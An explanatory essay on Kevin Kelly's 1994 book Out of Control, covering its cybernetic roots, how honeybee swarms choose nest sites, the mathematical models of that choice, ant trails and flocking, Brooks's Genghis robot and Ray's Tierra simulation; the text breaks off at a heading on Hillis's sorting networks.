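# Kevin Kelly's Out of Control and the Idea of the Hive Mind

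## What is Out of Control, and where did it come from?

Kevin Kelly's *Out of Control* (1994) is a popular science book about systems that run themselves. Kelly, an American magazine editor, reported on beehives, restored prairies, insect-like robots, markets and computer programs that evolve, and concluded that the same rules govern them all. He argues that such systems work best as swarms, in which many simple parts react to their neighbours and nobody is in charge. The title refers to his claim that people who want machines with the powers of a swarm will have to give up some control over them.

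### Kevin Kelly

Kelly, born in Pennsylvania in 1952, left the University of Rhode Island after one year and holds no degree. He spent most of the 1970s as a photographer in remote parts of Asia. According to his *Biography*, he edited the *Whole Earth Review* from 1984 to 1990. The *Review* descended from Stewart Brand's *Whole Earth Catalog*, a guide to tools and books that was popular in the American counterculture. By Kelly's account, the *Review* covered virtual reality, ecological restoration and artificial life before any other consumer magazine. In 1992 he became founding executive editor of *Wired*, a magazine about digital technology conceived by Louis Rossetto and Jane Metcalfe and first published in early 1993. He stayed until 1999. He researched and wrote *Out of Control* between 1990 and 1994, as he moved from the *Review* to *Wired*.

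Substack's notes to a 2026 interview with Kelly trace *Out of Control* to the first conference on artificial life, held at Los Alamos National Laboratory in New Mexico in 1987. Kelly went as a journalist and posted running notes to the WELL, an early online community he had helped launch. He has never claimed to be a scientist, and in *Anthills of the interface*, Cooper James's interview with him for the Independent, he called himself a "science groupie".

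### The sciences behind the book

Late in *Out of Control*, Kelly describes the book as an update on cybernetics. Cybernetics is the study of control in animals and machines, and its central idea is feedback. A thermostat, for example, compares a room's temperature with a target and switches the heating on or off, and the body holds its own temperature steady by a similar loop. The field took shape in the 1940s at the Macy Conferences, small invitation-only gatherings where the mathematicians Norbert Wiener and John von Neumann met physiologists, psychiatrists and anthropologists such as Margaret Mead. The participants routinely treated living things as machines and machines as living things. Von Neumann, for instance, compared the speed of neurons with that of vacuum tubes.

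Kelly gives special weight to a larger meeting on self-organising systems, which drew four hundred men to Chicago in May 1959. Joachim Weyl, research director of the US Office of Naval Research, opened it by saying that such a system needs memory, random variation for selection to work on, and subordination, which he also called the executive function. Kelly writes that Weyl had outlined all of Out of Control 35 years early. (Kelly also wrongly places the speech before the DNA model, which Watson and Crick published in 1953.) The tribute is a little odd, since Kelly says a beehive has no executive. But he does not reject hierarchy altogether, and in his chapter on robots he praises nesting one level of control inside another.

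Kelly says cybernetics had died by the late 1970s. He blames the flow of research money into artificial intelligence, the remaining cyberneticians' turn to the regress of observers observing observers, and the computers of the day. The last of these best explains the work he reports. To test a cybernetic theory, a researcher needed a whole computer to experiment with at will, but universities ran their mainframes on queued batches of punch cards. Cheap personal computers removed this obstacle. Chris Langton, who later organised the Los Alamos meeting, started his first artificial-life experiments on an Apple II.

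Artificial life is the study of lifelike behaviour in software, robots or chemistry. Katherine Hayles recounts that Francisco Varela and Paul Bourgine traced the field's origins to cybernetics in their introduction to the papers from the first European conference on artificial life.

Complexity science, the remaining body of work, is the search for laws common to all systems of many interacting parts, from cells to economies. One of its centres is the Santa Fe Institute in New Mexico, where Kelly did some of his reporting. Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist who directed a programme there, reviewed the book for Technology Review. In her review, also titled *Out of Control*, Mitchell (1995) describes both fields as part of a revival of the cybernetic ambition to unify the sciences, after a lull in the 1970s and early 1980s.

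### The book and its first readers

Addison-Wesley published the American hardcover in July 1994, at 521 pages, with the subtitle *The Rise of Neo-Biological Civilization*. Fourth Estate subtitled the British edition *The New Biology of Machines*, which Kelly's own biography gives as *The New Biology of Machines, Economic and Social Systems*. Kelly told James that the subtitle had at one time been *The Rise of Artificial Evolution*, which may describe the contents best. About seven of the 24 chapters cover evolution, in nature and in computers, while one covers the hive mind, for which people now remember the book.

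Kelly visits people and describes what they are building. He reports from Xerox's research laboratory in Palo Alto, a replanted prairie in Illinois, a military simulation centre near the Pentagon, a robot battle in San Francisco and Biosphere 2, a giant sealed greenhouse in the Arizona desert where a crew tried to live off its own recycled air, water and crops. He closes with a 24-page annotated bibliography but gives no detailed references for individual claims, so readers often have no easy way to trace a number they doubt.

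*Out of Control* starts with the convergence of "the made and the born" and with bees, then moves on to robots that have no central brain. The next chapters cover ecosystems, the history of automatic control, and sealed worlds such as Biosphere 2, followed by a group on industry, network economics and electronic money. Kelly then turns to simulated worlds, programs that breed solutions to problems, and biologists who think natural selection cannot fully explain evolution. After chapters on prediction and the fate of cybernetics, he ends with "The Nine Laws of God", which condenses the book into nine principles for making something from nothing.

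The title of that chapter goes back to a line Brand wrote in the early *Whole Earth Catalogs*, "we are as gods and might as well get good at it". Howard Rheingold's review of *Out of Control* presents the nine laws as Kelly's reply, 25 years later. Kelly told Rheingold that he could have called the book "Whole Systems". Rheingold praises the book as a colleague of Kelly's, since both men edited the *Whole Earth Review*.

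Reviewers with no such tie also mostly liked the book. Kirkus Reviews (1994) found it rewarding and convincing, though its organisation seemed to them as uncontrolled as the processes Kelly described. Patrick Skene Catling (1994) read it twice, and in his Spectator review, *Beyond the reach of our own understanding*, he compared Kelly's nerve to that of H. G. Wells but said that Kelly reached his conclusions more by intuition than by logic. Mark L. Shelton was hostile. In a trade review that AbeBooks reprints, he called the book a "gee-whiz hodgepodge" with a fawning account of Biosphere 2, a project already widely discredited, and complained that for Kelly civilisation consisted of people with an internet address. Shelton's point about Biosphere 2 has some force, because Kelly opens the book there.

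### The made and the born

Out of Control opens with Kelly sitting in an airtight glass cottage in Arizona, a test module for living in space. Plants, soil and marsh microbes turn his breath and waste back into air, water and food, and fans, pipes and pumps keep the cycle going. Neither the greenery nor the machinery could keep him alive on its own. To Kelly, the cottage is a small, clear example of a change happening everywhere, in which the realm of the born (all of nature) and the realm of the made (everything people construct) are becoming one.

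He reaches this thesis from a problem in engineering. People have made artefacts so complicated that the usual way of building, which he calls clockwork logic, no longer works for them. Cells, meadows and brains are at least as complicated, and they work, so engineers will have to learn how living systems do it and apply the same principles to machines. Kelly says that this has begun, and *Out of Control* lists the traits that engineers had already transferred: self-replication, self-governance, limited self-repair, mild evolution and partial learning. People also engineer living things. Generations of gatherers bred the carrot from the root of a wild weed, Queen Anne's lace, and Kelly counts carrots and milk cows as human inventions as much as steam engines. Genetic engineers continue the breeders' work with finer tools. He concedes that machines and life seem to converge partly because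 people keep stretching the meanings of both words, but he insists that made things really are becoming more lifelike and life more engineered.

Kelly moves between a modest thesis and a bold one. The modest thesis is that biology offers engineers useful methods. The bold one is that "no logic except bio-logic can assemble a thinking device", or any workable system of great size. His list, with its qualifiers ("limited", "mild", "partial"), supports only the modest thesis. One of his own examples of lifelike systems, the world's telephone networks, counts against the bold thesis because engineers planned those networks in great detail.

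### Four terms

Kelly coined the word *vivisystem* for any system, born or made, that behaves in a lifelike way. Examples include beehives, coral reefs, telephone networks and economies. According to James, a vivisystem needs a plentiful supply of energy and a collection of units that act independently, influence one another, and have no central control. The influence has to be non-linear, meaning that effects are not proportional to causes, so a small push may have no effect or a very large one. The term was easy to misunderstand from the start. Publishers Weekly's notice of *Out of Control* defined vivisystems as engineered systems, which left out the natural ones.

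A *hive mind* is purposeful group behaviour that no member directs or fully understands. Kelly describes an ant colony moving to a new nest. Many workers carry eggs and larvae west towards it, others carry them back east just as fast, and others run back and forth carrying nothing. No ant sees the whole operation, yet the colony chooses a site and moves there.

*Self-organisation* is order that arises from local interactions among parts, without a plan or a leader. James's example is the termite mound, a tall, well-ventilated structure that a colony builds without an architect. By then, a computer model could imitate its construction.

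*Emergence* is the appearance in a whole of behaviour that none of its parts shows alone. It differs from self-organisation, which concerns how a pattern comes about rather than how it relates to the parts. In Kelly's figures for the honeybee, which James quotes, a single bee has a memory of six days, but the hive has a memory of three months, twice as long as the average bee lives. The hive's weight of about 50 pounds is not emergent, because it is just the sum of the weights of what is in it. The hive's memory cannot be such a sum, because no average bee lives long enough to hold it.

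### Wheeler and Morgan

The word *superorganism* and the example of the insect colony are both older than computers. In "The Ant-Colony as an Organism" (1911), William Morton Wheeler, an American authority on ants, argued that an ant colony is literally an organism, and he extended the claim to termites, social bees and wasps. He later called the colony a *superorganism*, which Kelly interprets as a way to distinguish the literal claim from the loose metaphor.

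Wheeler got the term *emergence* from the philosopher C. Lloyd Morgan, whose *Emergent Evolution* appeared in 1923. Morgan held that at certain points something new in kind appears, not just more of what was there before. He illustrated this with a Robert Browning poem in which a musician combines three sounds to make "not a fourth sound, but a star". Wheeler took up the idea in his essay *Emergent Evolution and the Social*, which an editor's note in Forel's *The Social World of the Ants* lists among his works. He wrote some 50 monographs on the details of ant behaviour and was not a mystic. Emergence appealed to him because it let him study the parts minutely and still treat the colony as a real thing with its own properties.

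Kelly admits that nobody in Wheeler's time could say how the higher level came out of the lower, and that the matter was still vague when he wrote. Calling a hive's behaviour emergent therefore describes it without yet explaining it. Kelly nevertheless draws a law from the idea. He says that no mathematics and no amount of study of a single bee will reveal the hive, and that the only sure way to learn what a system will do is to run it. This combines two claims. The stronger is that nobody can work out the whole from the parts at all. The weaker is that there is no shortcut, so anyone who wants to know the outcome must let the system run, in the world or in a faithful simulation. Most of the computer experiments in the book depend on the weaker claim, since their makers put simple rules into a machine and wait to see what comes out. Kelly later argued in much the same way against *thinkism*,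 his name for the belief that enough intelligence can solve problems by thought alone.

### What a swarm can do, and what it costs

Kelly argues that swarms can do things that planners cannot. In *Formication in the new world*, Fiammetta Rocco (1994) highlights his comparison of an ant with Ambler, a walking robot that Carnegie Mellon University built to explore other planets. Ambler stood 19 feet tall, weighed two tons and redrew an internal map of its surroundings after every step. An ant that weighed a hundredth of a gram and had no map crossed a courtyard twice in the time Ambler took to cross it once. An ant colony, similarly, works without a leader. Susan Stepney's review of *Out of Control* (1996) lists the advantages that Kelly claims for such systems: they adapt, evolve, survive damage, grow without a fixed limit and produce novelty.

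In Stepney's summary, the same systems are never optimal, and nobody can fully predict, understand or control them. They also take time to grow and cannot simply be switched on. Clockwork systems remain the better choice for jobs that demand complete control. For everything else, Kelly recommends in his own summary of *Out of Control* that builders instil guidelines and self-governance in their machines and relinquish "some of our total control".

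## How does a hive decide when no one is in charge?

Kelly's main example of a hive mind is a swarm of honeybees choosing a new home. The queen has no say and follows the others when they leave. In Kelly's telling, half a dozen workers inspect tree hollows and wall cavities, then return to the resting swarm and dance on its surface, more theatrically for better sites. Other bees visit the sites with the most intense dances and join those dances when they return. Popular sites attract more and more bees until one dance dominates, and the swarm chooses the site with the biggest crowd. Kelly calls it "an election hall of idiots" and says that it works marvellously.

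*Out of Control* develops the idea of a vivisystem by listing four traits of such a distributed system. It has no central control. Its members are autonomous, each reacting to its own internal rules and the conditions around it, without orders. They have many links to one another but none to a hub. Influence runs in loops, so that A affects B while B affects A. Kelly adds that nobody had yet systematically studied how much each trait matters, and that all real systems mix swarm-like and clockwork organisation. Biologists have since worked out in detail how a bee colony decides.

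### How a swarm finds a home

In the 1950s the German zoologist Martin Lindauer noticed that some bees dancing on a swarm carried no pollen or nectar, and worked out that they were reporting nest sites. Thomas Seeley of Cornell University took up the problem in the mid-1990s. With Kirk Visscher and Kevin Passino, he described a decade of results in American Scientist in 2006.

A strong colony divides in late spring or early summer. The queen leaves with about half the workers, and up to 10,000 bees hang in a cluster from a branch. Several hundred of them, far more than Kelly's half dozen, go scouting, while the rest keep still and save energy. The scouts find a dozen or more cavities. A good one holds more than 20 litres, sits several metres up, and has a small, south-facing entrance at the floor of the cavity. In Seeley's unpublished figures, a colony's chance of surviving the winter is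 74 per cent in a 40-litre hive and 28 per cent in a 15-litre one.

A returning scout reports a site with a waggle dance. She runs forward while shaking her abdomen, then circles back to the start, which completes one circuit. The angle of the run gives the direction of the site, and the length of the run gives the distance. She dances more circuits for a better site. After her first visit to an excellent site she may dance 100 or more, and after a mediocre one perhaps a dozen. Seeley and Buhrman (2001) found that a scout adds circuits by dancing both longer and faster. She speeds up by shortening the return part of each circuit, which is why dances for good sites look livelier.

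A bee that follows a dance flies to the site and inspects it herself, and she dances for it only if she also finds it good. "Idiots" is therefore a little unfair, since the swarm depends on hundreds of separate and fairly careful judgements. But hardly any scout compares one site with another. Seeley and Visscher (2008), in *Sensory coding of nest site value in honeybee swarms*, offered swarms a 40-litre and a 15-litre box and marked the first few scouts at each. Every marked scout visited and reported on just one box. Only the swarm as a whole compared the two, which is what Kelly means by a hive mind.

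### Why the dances shrink

Kelly's version describes only growth, in which dances bring visitors to a site and those visitors bring more. Growth alone would favour whichever site the scouts found first. In Seeley's experiments with one excellent box and four mediocre ones, scouts never found the excellent box first, yet swarms chose it in four trials out of five.

The hive reaches a decision partly because each scout loses interest in her site. She returns to it several times and dances after each visit, but each dance is about 15 circuits shorter than the last. Suppose one scout starts at 90 circuits and another, from a poorer site, starts at 45. The first will dance 315 circuits in total (90 + 75 + 60 + 45 + 30 + 15), and the second will dance 90 (45 + 30 + 15). The first scout's opening dance is twice as long, but she dances 3.5 times as many circuits overall because her dances are both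 longer and more numerous.

A scout that starts at *C* circuits and drops *d* on each return dances about *C*(*C* + *d*)/(2*d*) circuits in all, so for long dances the total grows roughly with the square of the first dance. The American Scientist article overstates this growth by calling it "nearly exponential". The result does not depend on the exact decay. Seeley measured a loss of 15.7 circuits per return in an earlier study, which makes the ratio 3.5, and Seeley and Visscher measured 17.2, which makes it 3.4.

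Real scouts are much less regular than those in the example. Of the 51 marked bees that danced at all, 24 danced on one return only. Scouts from the larger box averaged 89 circuits in total, about three times the average of 29 for scouts from the smaller box. On first returns alone, the larger box's average was already about two and a half times the smaller's, so repeated dancing widened the gap by less than the example suggests. The larger box also got more dancing because 80 per cent of its visitors danced, compared with 49 per cent of the smaller box's.

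Individual bees also varied so much that one scout from the better box out-danced one from the poorer box only 81 per cent of the time. When Seeley and Visscher drew groups of six from their data, the group from the better box out-danced the other every time. A swarm can tolerate unreliable members once enough of them report on each site, but it is more vulnerable at the start. In the one trial of five that went wrong, only two scouts had found the excellent box, and neither danced for it.

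Shrinking dances also help the swarm balance speed and accuracy, as Seeley, Visscher and Passino found using a computer model. When the simulated dances shrank faster than real ones, the swarm took longer to decide. When they shrank more slowly, decisions failed because several sites quickly gathered strong support. The balance was good when dances shrank by 15 to 20 circuits per visit, and real bees fall within or very near that range.

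### Stop signals and the quorum

Scouts also interfere with their rivals by giving them a stop signal, in which a bee butts a dancer with her head and vibrates briefly. The University of Bristol's *House-hunting honey bees shed light on how human brains come to a decision* describes the experiment that established this in 2011. Seeley, Visscher and Thomas Schlegel gave swarms two identical boxes and painted the scouts pink or yellow according to the box they visited. While the two swarms were still choosing, dancers received 213 stop signals from scouts of the other colour and 24 from scouts of their own. A single signal rarely has an immediate effect, but a dancer who receives several becomes more likely to quit.

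A swarm begins preparing to fly to a new nest when enough scouts are at one site at the same time, even if the dancers still disagree. Seeley and Visscher tested this on Appledore Island, off the coast of Maine, which has almost no natural nest holes. They offered swarms two equally good boxes in different directions. The bees began preparing to fly when about 15 of them were at one of the boxes together, and the swarms routinely took off while scouts were still dancing strongly for both. Agreement among the dancers therefore could not be the trigger, although they nearly always agree by the end.

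This pointed to a quorum, meaning enough scouts at one site. To test this, the researchers placed five good boxes side by side so that the scouts visiting the site would spread out among them. If scouts respond to a crowd at the entrance, this should delay the swarm's takeoff. Takeoff was indeed later, after 442 minutes on average, compared with 196 minutes with a single box.

Kelly was right that the biggest crowd wins, but the crowd that matters is the scouts at the new nest site. Scouts who meet a quorum there return to the cluster and press against other bees with a high-pitched vibration called piping, which prompts those bees to warm their flight muscles. Warming usually takes an hour or more, and by the end the remaining dancers are usually all dancing for the same site. Stop signals also help, because after a quorum is reached, scouts direct them at dancers for either site, which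 ends recruitment. Agreement still matters because a swarm that takes off with its scouts divided cannot fly away together and has to settle again.

### Ant trails and flocks

Ants reach similar decisions without dancing. In small ants of the genus *Temnothorax*, according to *Minimal Organizational Requirements for the Ascription of Animal Personality to Social Groups*, a scout leads one nestmate at a time to a possible nest. The poorer the site, the longer she waits before fetching another. Once enough scouts are recruiting for one site, they carry nestmates there instead of leading them, which is faster and soon completes the choice. Like the bees, they recruit more strongly for better sites and commit to one when its support reaches a threshold.

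Each ant does even less to form a foraging trail. An ant that has found food lays a scent called a pheromone on the way home. Other ants tend to follow the scent and add to it, so a busy trail attracts more traffic. Around 1990 Jean-Louis Deneubourg and colleagues in Brussels gave Argentine ants a bridge with two equal branches. The ants used both branches at first, then nearly all settled on one. The branch they settled on varied from trial to trial.

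A short formula fitted the results. If *A* ants have crossed one branch and *B* the other, the chance that the next ant takes the first is (20 + *A*)² divided by (20 + *A*)² + (20 + *B*)². When the counts are low, the 20 dominates and the choice is close to even. After 100 crossings on one branch and 50 on the other, the next ant has about a 75 per cent chance of taking the busier branch. This is higher than that branch's two-thirds share of crossings so far, so its lead grows. When one branch was shorter, the ants usually settled on it. Ants that took it got back sooner, so its scent built up first without any ant having to measure either branch.

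Pheromone evaporates, so a trail fades unless ants renew it, roughly as support for a nest site fades when bees' dances shrink. This lets a colony abandon a route to food that has run out, but evaporation can be too slow. When the Brussels group opened the short branch only after the ants had marked the long one, most of the traffic stayed on the long one. Programmers who later used artificial ants to search for short routes made the pheromone evaporate faster, partly to avoid this problem.

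Flocking requires coordination but no choice between options. In 1987 Craig Reynolds, a computer graphics researcher, published a program in which simulated birds, called boids, follow three rules. Each boid steers away from neighbours that are too close, matches the speed and direction of those nearby, and moves towards the centre of the local group. No boid perceives the whole flock or follows a leader. On screen, the boids wheel, split around obstacles and rejoin so convincingly that film-makers used the method for the bats in *Batman Returns* (1992).

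Several sets of rules can produce much the same flock, so a convincing simulation does not prove that birds follow its rules. Researchers must also measure the animals. Physicists who filmed starlings over Rome reported in 2008 that each bird responds to its nearest six or seven neighbours, however far away they are, whereas a boid responds to everything within a fixed distance. A 2011 study of schooling fish found that they line up as a by-product of how they approach and avoid each other, with no sign that they deliberately match one another's direction.

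### Can anyone predict the hive from the bee?

Kelly claims that no mathematics will reveal the hive and that only running it will. He calls this "a universal law of vivisystems". Two ideas from outside his book help test the claim.

The physicist Stephen Wolfram introduced the term "computational irreducibility" in the 1980s. A process is irreducible if no calculation gives its outcome faster than following it step by step. Wolfram studied rows of black and white cells in which each cell's next colour depends on its own colour and those of its two neighbours. Under his Rule 90, a cell turns black if exactly one of its neighbours is black. Starting from a single black cell, the black cells match the positions of the odd numbers in Pascal's triangle, so anyone can calculate the millionth row without drawing the earlier ones. Rule 30 is almost as simple, but it produces an irregular pattern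 for which nobody knows a general shortcut. Wolfram thinks none exists, but this is unproved. Both rules use simple parts that react only to their neighbours, so those features alone cannot make a system unpredictable.

The other idea is weak emergence, which the philosopher Mark Bedau defined in 1997. A property of a whole is weakly emergent if simulation is the only way to derive it from the parts, their interactions and the starting conditions. A strongly emergent whole would have causal powers that its parts and their interactions do not determine, even in principle. Bedau found that idea "uncomfortably like magic". Kelly's phrasing sometimes suggests strong emergence, but he accepts that running the system reveals the pattern, so his view is one of weak emergence. His law then amounts to the claim that every vivisystem is irreducible.

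Some of Kelly's own examples don't support it. One in *Out of Control* is the whirlpool in a draining sink, which keeps its shape while the water passes through it. Physicists use a few equations for flowing water to explain why such a vortex spins faster towards the middle, without tracking individual molecules.

For bees, the equations are shorter still. Reina, Marshall and colleagues (2016), in *Model of the best-of-N nest-site selection process in honeybees*, use one equation per site. With two sites, let *A* and *B* be the shares of scouts committed to each and *U* the share still uncommitted. Then:

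change in *A* = discovery × *U* − abandonment × *A* + recruitment × *U* × *A* − stopping × *A* × *B*

Each word stands for a rate. Uncommitted scouts find the site on their own or follow a dance to it, while committed ones lose interest or receive stop signals from scouts committed to the other site. The equation for *B* has the same form.

Pais, Hogan and colleagues (2013), in *A Mechanism for Value-Sensitive Decision-Making*, analysed the case where both sites have the same value, *v*. They set the rates of discovery and recruitment equal to *v* and the rate of abandonment to 1/*v*, so that scouts join a good site quickly and leave it slowly. Subtracting one camp's equation from the other's cancels the discovery terms. It also cancels the stopping terms, because clashes between the camps take equal numbers of scouts from both. The lead therefore changes at a rate equal to its size multiplied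 by (*v* × *U* − 1/*v*), where *U* is the uncommitted share, so a small lead grows only if *U* is larger than 1/*v*².

Stop signals therefore favour the larger camp only indirectly, by releasing scouts from both camps. The larger camp has more dancers, so it recruits more of the freed scouts. When the rate of stopping is low, too few scouts are free and the swarm stays evenly split. Above a critical rate, 4*v*³/(*v*² − 1)² for two sites of equal value *v*, the split becomes unstable and the swarm picks one site at random. The critical rate is about 3.6 for two sites of value 2 and about 0.9 for two sites of value 5. A swarm with a rate of 2 would choose one of the value-5 sites, but would stay split between the value-2 sites, leaving some scouts free to find a better one.

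Researchers can derive this result mathematically without simulating each bee, and they can also use the mathematics to find things observers hadn't seen. When Reina and colleagues extended the analysis to three or more equal sites, they found that those rates no longer broke the tie. A swarm could still choose with revised rates, but the ratio of signalling to scouts' independent activity needed to guarantee a choice rose with the square of the number of sites. This implies a limit to how many equally good sites a swarm can weigh at once.

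The evidence for these models is mostly qualitative. Pais and colleagues note that theirs fits the swarms that picked one good box over four mediocre ones, but no one can measure *v* directly from a hollow tree. The equations also describe averages. They give the conditions for a choice between two equal sites, but one has to watch a particular swarm to learn which it will pick, because that depends on chance events early on. No one could have written the stopping term from a study of a single bee, because a lone bee has no other bees to stop. Kelly is right that the hive is not visible in the isolated insect, but he is wrong to conclude that mathematics cannot describe it. Later in the same chapter of *Out of Control*, he himself hopes to learn more about "the mathematical properties of generic swarm processing".

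In one mathematical model, a group can break out of deadlock without high connectivity, the third of Kelly's four marks. The bee equations assume that every scout is equally likely to meet every other, but Gray, Franci and colleagues (2017), in *Multi-agent decision-making dynamics inspired by honeybees*, gave each member a fixed set of neighbours. In their model a member's opinion fades at one rate, while its neighbours' opinions pull on it at another. If nothing favours either option, the group leaves deadlock once the pull is stronger than the fading. This holds even in a sparse network, as long as some chain of influence leads from each member to every other.

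This makes Wheeler's superorganism seem less mysterious. *Psychophysical Laws and the Superorganism* uses the same equations to treat the colony as a single animal in a perception experiment, with the quality of the nest sites as the stimulus and the colony's choice as the response. Pais and colleagues had already found that the smallest difference in value their model swarm can reliably detect depends on the average value of the sites, much as a person notices an extra 100 grams in a light bag but not in a heavy one.

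### Shared genes and shared interests

Judging by the models, insects need more to become a colony than the two things Kelly says are enough, very large numbers and communication. A swarm of the same size with the same dances would often fail to choose if the decay were slower. Natural selection tuned the decay and the quorum over a very long time by eliminating colonies that chose badly or too late.

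Selection also gave the bees a common interest. In 1964 the British biologist William Hamilton explained that a gene for helping relatives can spread if the benefit to the relative, multiplied by the degree of relatedness, exceeds the loss to the helper. Kelly mentions that the workers are sisters, but most are half-sisters, because a queen mates with a dozen or so males. Their average relatedness is about 0.3, compared with 0.5 for human sisters. The scouts' common interest comes at least as much from the fact that very few of them will ever reproduce. The survival of their genes depends on the queen's later offspring, and therefore on the colony surviving the winter. A scout gains nothing by exaggerating the quality of a bad hole, so the others can trust her dance enough to go and look.

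Reina and colleagues state this condition explicitly. They look for the best group decision in groups whose members' interests align, and acknowledge that many groups have conflicts. Connecting people or AI agents lets them communicate but doesn't align their interests.

Even honeybees have conflicts over who reproduces. Workers cannot mate, but they can lay unfertilised eggs, which develop into males. A worker is more closely related to her own sons (0.5) than to the queen's sons (0.25), and more closely related to the queen's sons than to an average sister's sons (about 0.15). Each worker would therefore do best by laying eggs herself and preventing other workers from doing so. Workers do police one another, without anyone in charge. In 1989 Francis Ratnieks and Visscher reported that they eat most of the eggs other workers lay but spare many more of the queen's.

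## Can machines be grown and evolved instead of designed?

Natural selection produced the honeybee's dance and quorum without an engineer, and Kelly expected people to make machines much the same way. In *Out of Control* he quotes the computer designer Danny Hillis, who knew of only two ways to make extremely complicated things, engineering and evolution. Hillis thought evolution would make the more complex ones. Kelly called artificial evolution "the end of engineering's hegemony". His evidence came largely from work around 1990 on a walking robot, a world of self-copying programs and a computer that bred sorting methods.

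### Brooks's layered robots

Most roboticists of the 1980s gave their machines a central program that built a model of the surroundings, planned a route through the model and sent commands to the motors. Rodney Brooks of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) left out both the model and the planner. His *subsumption architecture* connects sensors to motors through layers of simple reflexes. The builder gets the lowest layer working, then adds another that can block or replace the lower layer's signals without changing the layer itself. When the upper layer stops sending signals, the lower one takes over again.

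*A Robot that Walks; Emergent Behaviors from a Carefully Evolved Network* (Brooks, 1989) describes how this works in Genghis, a six-legged robot that weighs about a kilogram. The controller consists of 57 finite state machines, small programs that switch between a few states when a message arrives or a timer runs out. Two of these programs per leg hold the leg in position, which is enough to make the robot stand.

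For walking, Brooks added three more machines per leg. One lifts the leg when it receives a trigger, another swings the leg forward whenever it is raised, and the third puts the raised leg down. Two other machines serve the whole robot. The first adds up how far forward or back the six legs are and shifts them all slightly to bring the sum to zero, so when one leg swings forward, the others move back a little. Because their feet are on the ground, this moves the body forward. The second sends out the triggers, either to three legs at once every 1.2 seconds or to one leg every 0.4 seconds.

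These 32 machines, 30 of them each confined to a single leg, make the robot walk, but it pitches heavily on rough ground. Brooks then added a layer that eases a leg back when it presses too hard. This reduced the pitching by 35 per cent, measured by the standard deviation of the tilt readings on a test course with one obstacle 5 centimetres high. A later layer that corrects for pitch brought the total reduction to 47 per cent. With the last layers in place, Genghis stands still until its infrared sensors detect a person, then follows that person.

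Kelly took from Brooks the phrase *bottom-up control*, which means steering a system through the rules its parts follow instead of through central orders. He says that no one place in Genghis governs walking. This is nearly right, but a single machine within the robot sets the order in which the legs lift, an exception that Kelly also reports from Brooks. Kelly says too that if someone disables a leg, the other five find a new gait, as a cockroach's legs do. Brooks reports no such test in his account of the robot, and he chose the pattern that the leg triggers follow.

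The slogan came from *Fast, Cheap and Out of Control* (Brooks and Flynn, 1989), which proposed exploring other planets with swarms of small robots, since Genghis had taken only 12 weeks from first idea to completion. Planners of a mission with one large rover will avoid rough ground, however interesting, because losing the rover would end the mission, whereas a mission with dozens of one-kilogram rovers can lose a few. "Out of control" meant that the robots would act without operators on Earth, who need minutes or hours to see a problem and respond. A robot that reacts to its own force sensors can correct a bad step at once.

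According to Kelly, engineers wore the phrase "fast, cheap, and out of control" on buttons at conferences before it became a title. Waldrop (1990) brought it to readers of *Science* in *Fast, Cheap, and Out of Control*. Errol Morris then used it for his 1997 documentary about Brooks and three other men, as *Fast, Cheap & Two Thumbs Up* recounts.

Brooks designed every reflex in Genghis by hand, despite the words "Carefully Evolved" in his paper's title. The robot is therefore good evidence for decentralised control, but not for the idea that machines can evolve. Other researchers tried evolution separately. Husbands and colleagues (1997), for example, argued for breeding robot controllers and described a robot whose visually guided behaviour had evolved. Brooks's approach reached millions of homes through iRobot, a company he co-founded in 1990. Its first Roomba vacuum cleaner, sold from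 2002, relied on simple reactions and had no map. In 2015 iRobot added a camera and a map so the robot could clean a whole floor in orderly rows.

### Ray's self-copying programs

Thomas Ray, an ecologist at the University of Delaware, wanted to evolve programs without a person choosing which ones survived. The usual method was the *genetic algorithm*, which John Holland had developed at the University of Michigan in the 1960s and 1970s. A programmer scores a population of candidate solutions and keeps the best. The computer then makes the next generation by changing the survivors at random (mutation) and splicing parts of two parents together (crossover). The programmer decides what counts as success, and the candidates don't copy themselves. Ray wanted programs that did, so that success would mean leaving more copies.

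Ray's system, Tierra, is a simulated computer with a machine language that can tolerate random changes. In ordinary machine code, nearly any mutation breaks the program. Ray used only 32 instructions, and a Tierran program locates places in memory by searching for a matching pattern instead of using a numbered address.

In *An Approach to the Synthesis of Life*, Ray (1991) started each run with a single hand-written program of 80 instructions, the "ancestor", in a memory with room for 60,000. The ancestor measures its own length, reserves that much memory, copies itself there one instruction at a time, and releases the copy as a separate program. All the programs take turns on the processor. Once memory is about 80 per cent full, the system starts deleting programs, beginning with the oldest and those that make the most errors. Most mutations occur during copying, when the system flips about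 one bit for every 1,000 to 2,500 instructions copied.

Within a few million instructions, shorter programs appeared that could not reproduce alone. Ray traced how one of them could arise from a change in a single bit. The ancestor marked the start of its copying routine with the pattern 1100 and its own end with 1110. The mutation changed 1100 to 1110, so the mutant measured itself as only 45 instructions long. Its offspring were that length and lacked the copying routine.

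The offspring could still reproduce, because programs in Tierra can run one another's code, though they cannot overwrite it. When a 45-instruction program searched for a copying routine, it found a neighbour's. Ray told Messenger, a University of Delaware magazine, that such a parasite is like someone reading a newspaper over your shoulder. The parasite does not harm its host directly, but it competes with the host for memory and processor time.

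Parasite and host populations rose and fell in cycles, because a parasite with no host nearby could not copy itself. Some 79-instruction programs were resistant to parasites. When Ray put a 45-instruction parasite between two of them, its descendants soon died out. A 51-instruction parasite later overcame the resistance. Other programs, which Ray called hyper-parasites, exploited the parasites. When a parasite ran a hyper-parasite's copying routine, the routine replaced the parasite's record of its own position and length. From then on, the parasite used its share of processor time to copy the hyper-parasite.

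After the parasites disappeared, 61-instruction programs evolved that could reproduce only beside their own kind. Then 27-instruction programs appeared between them and exploited this dependence.

Ray had designed none of these relationships, and they are the best evidence in Kelly's book that evolution in a computer can invent things. Kelly also reports Ray's larger claim that this evolution is essentially identical to nature's. Ray says in *Tierra*, a later summary, that the ability to replicate is the system's only clearly defined criterion of fitness. But his settings influenced which programs succeeded. If every program gets an equal slice of processor time, short ones have the advantage because they finish copying themselves sooner. When Ray gave longer programs a share more than proportionate to their length, programs grew, in one run to over 23,000 instructions.

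Parasites also helped keep the population varied. Ray started a community with 20 sizes of host and no mutation, and only eight sizes remained after 30 million instructions. When he repeated the run with one parasite added, 16 sizes remained, including the parasite. This was only one comparison, but Hillis made practical use of a similar effect.

### Hillis's sorting networks

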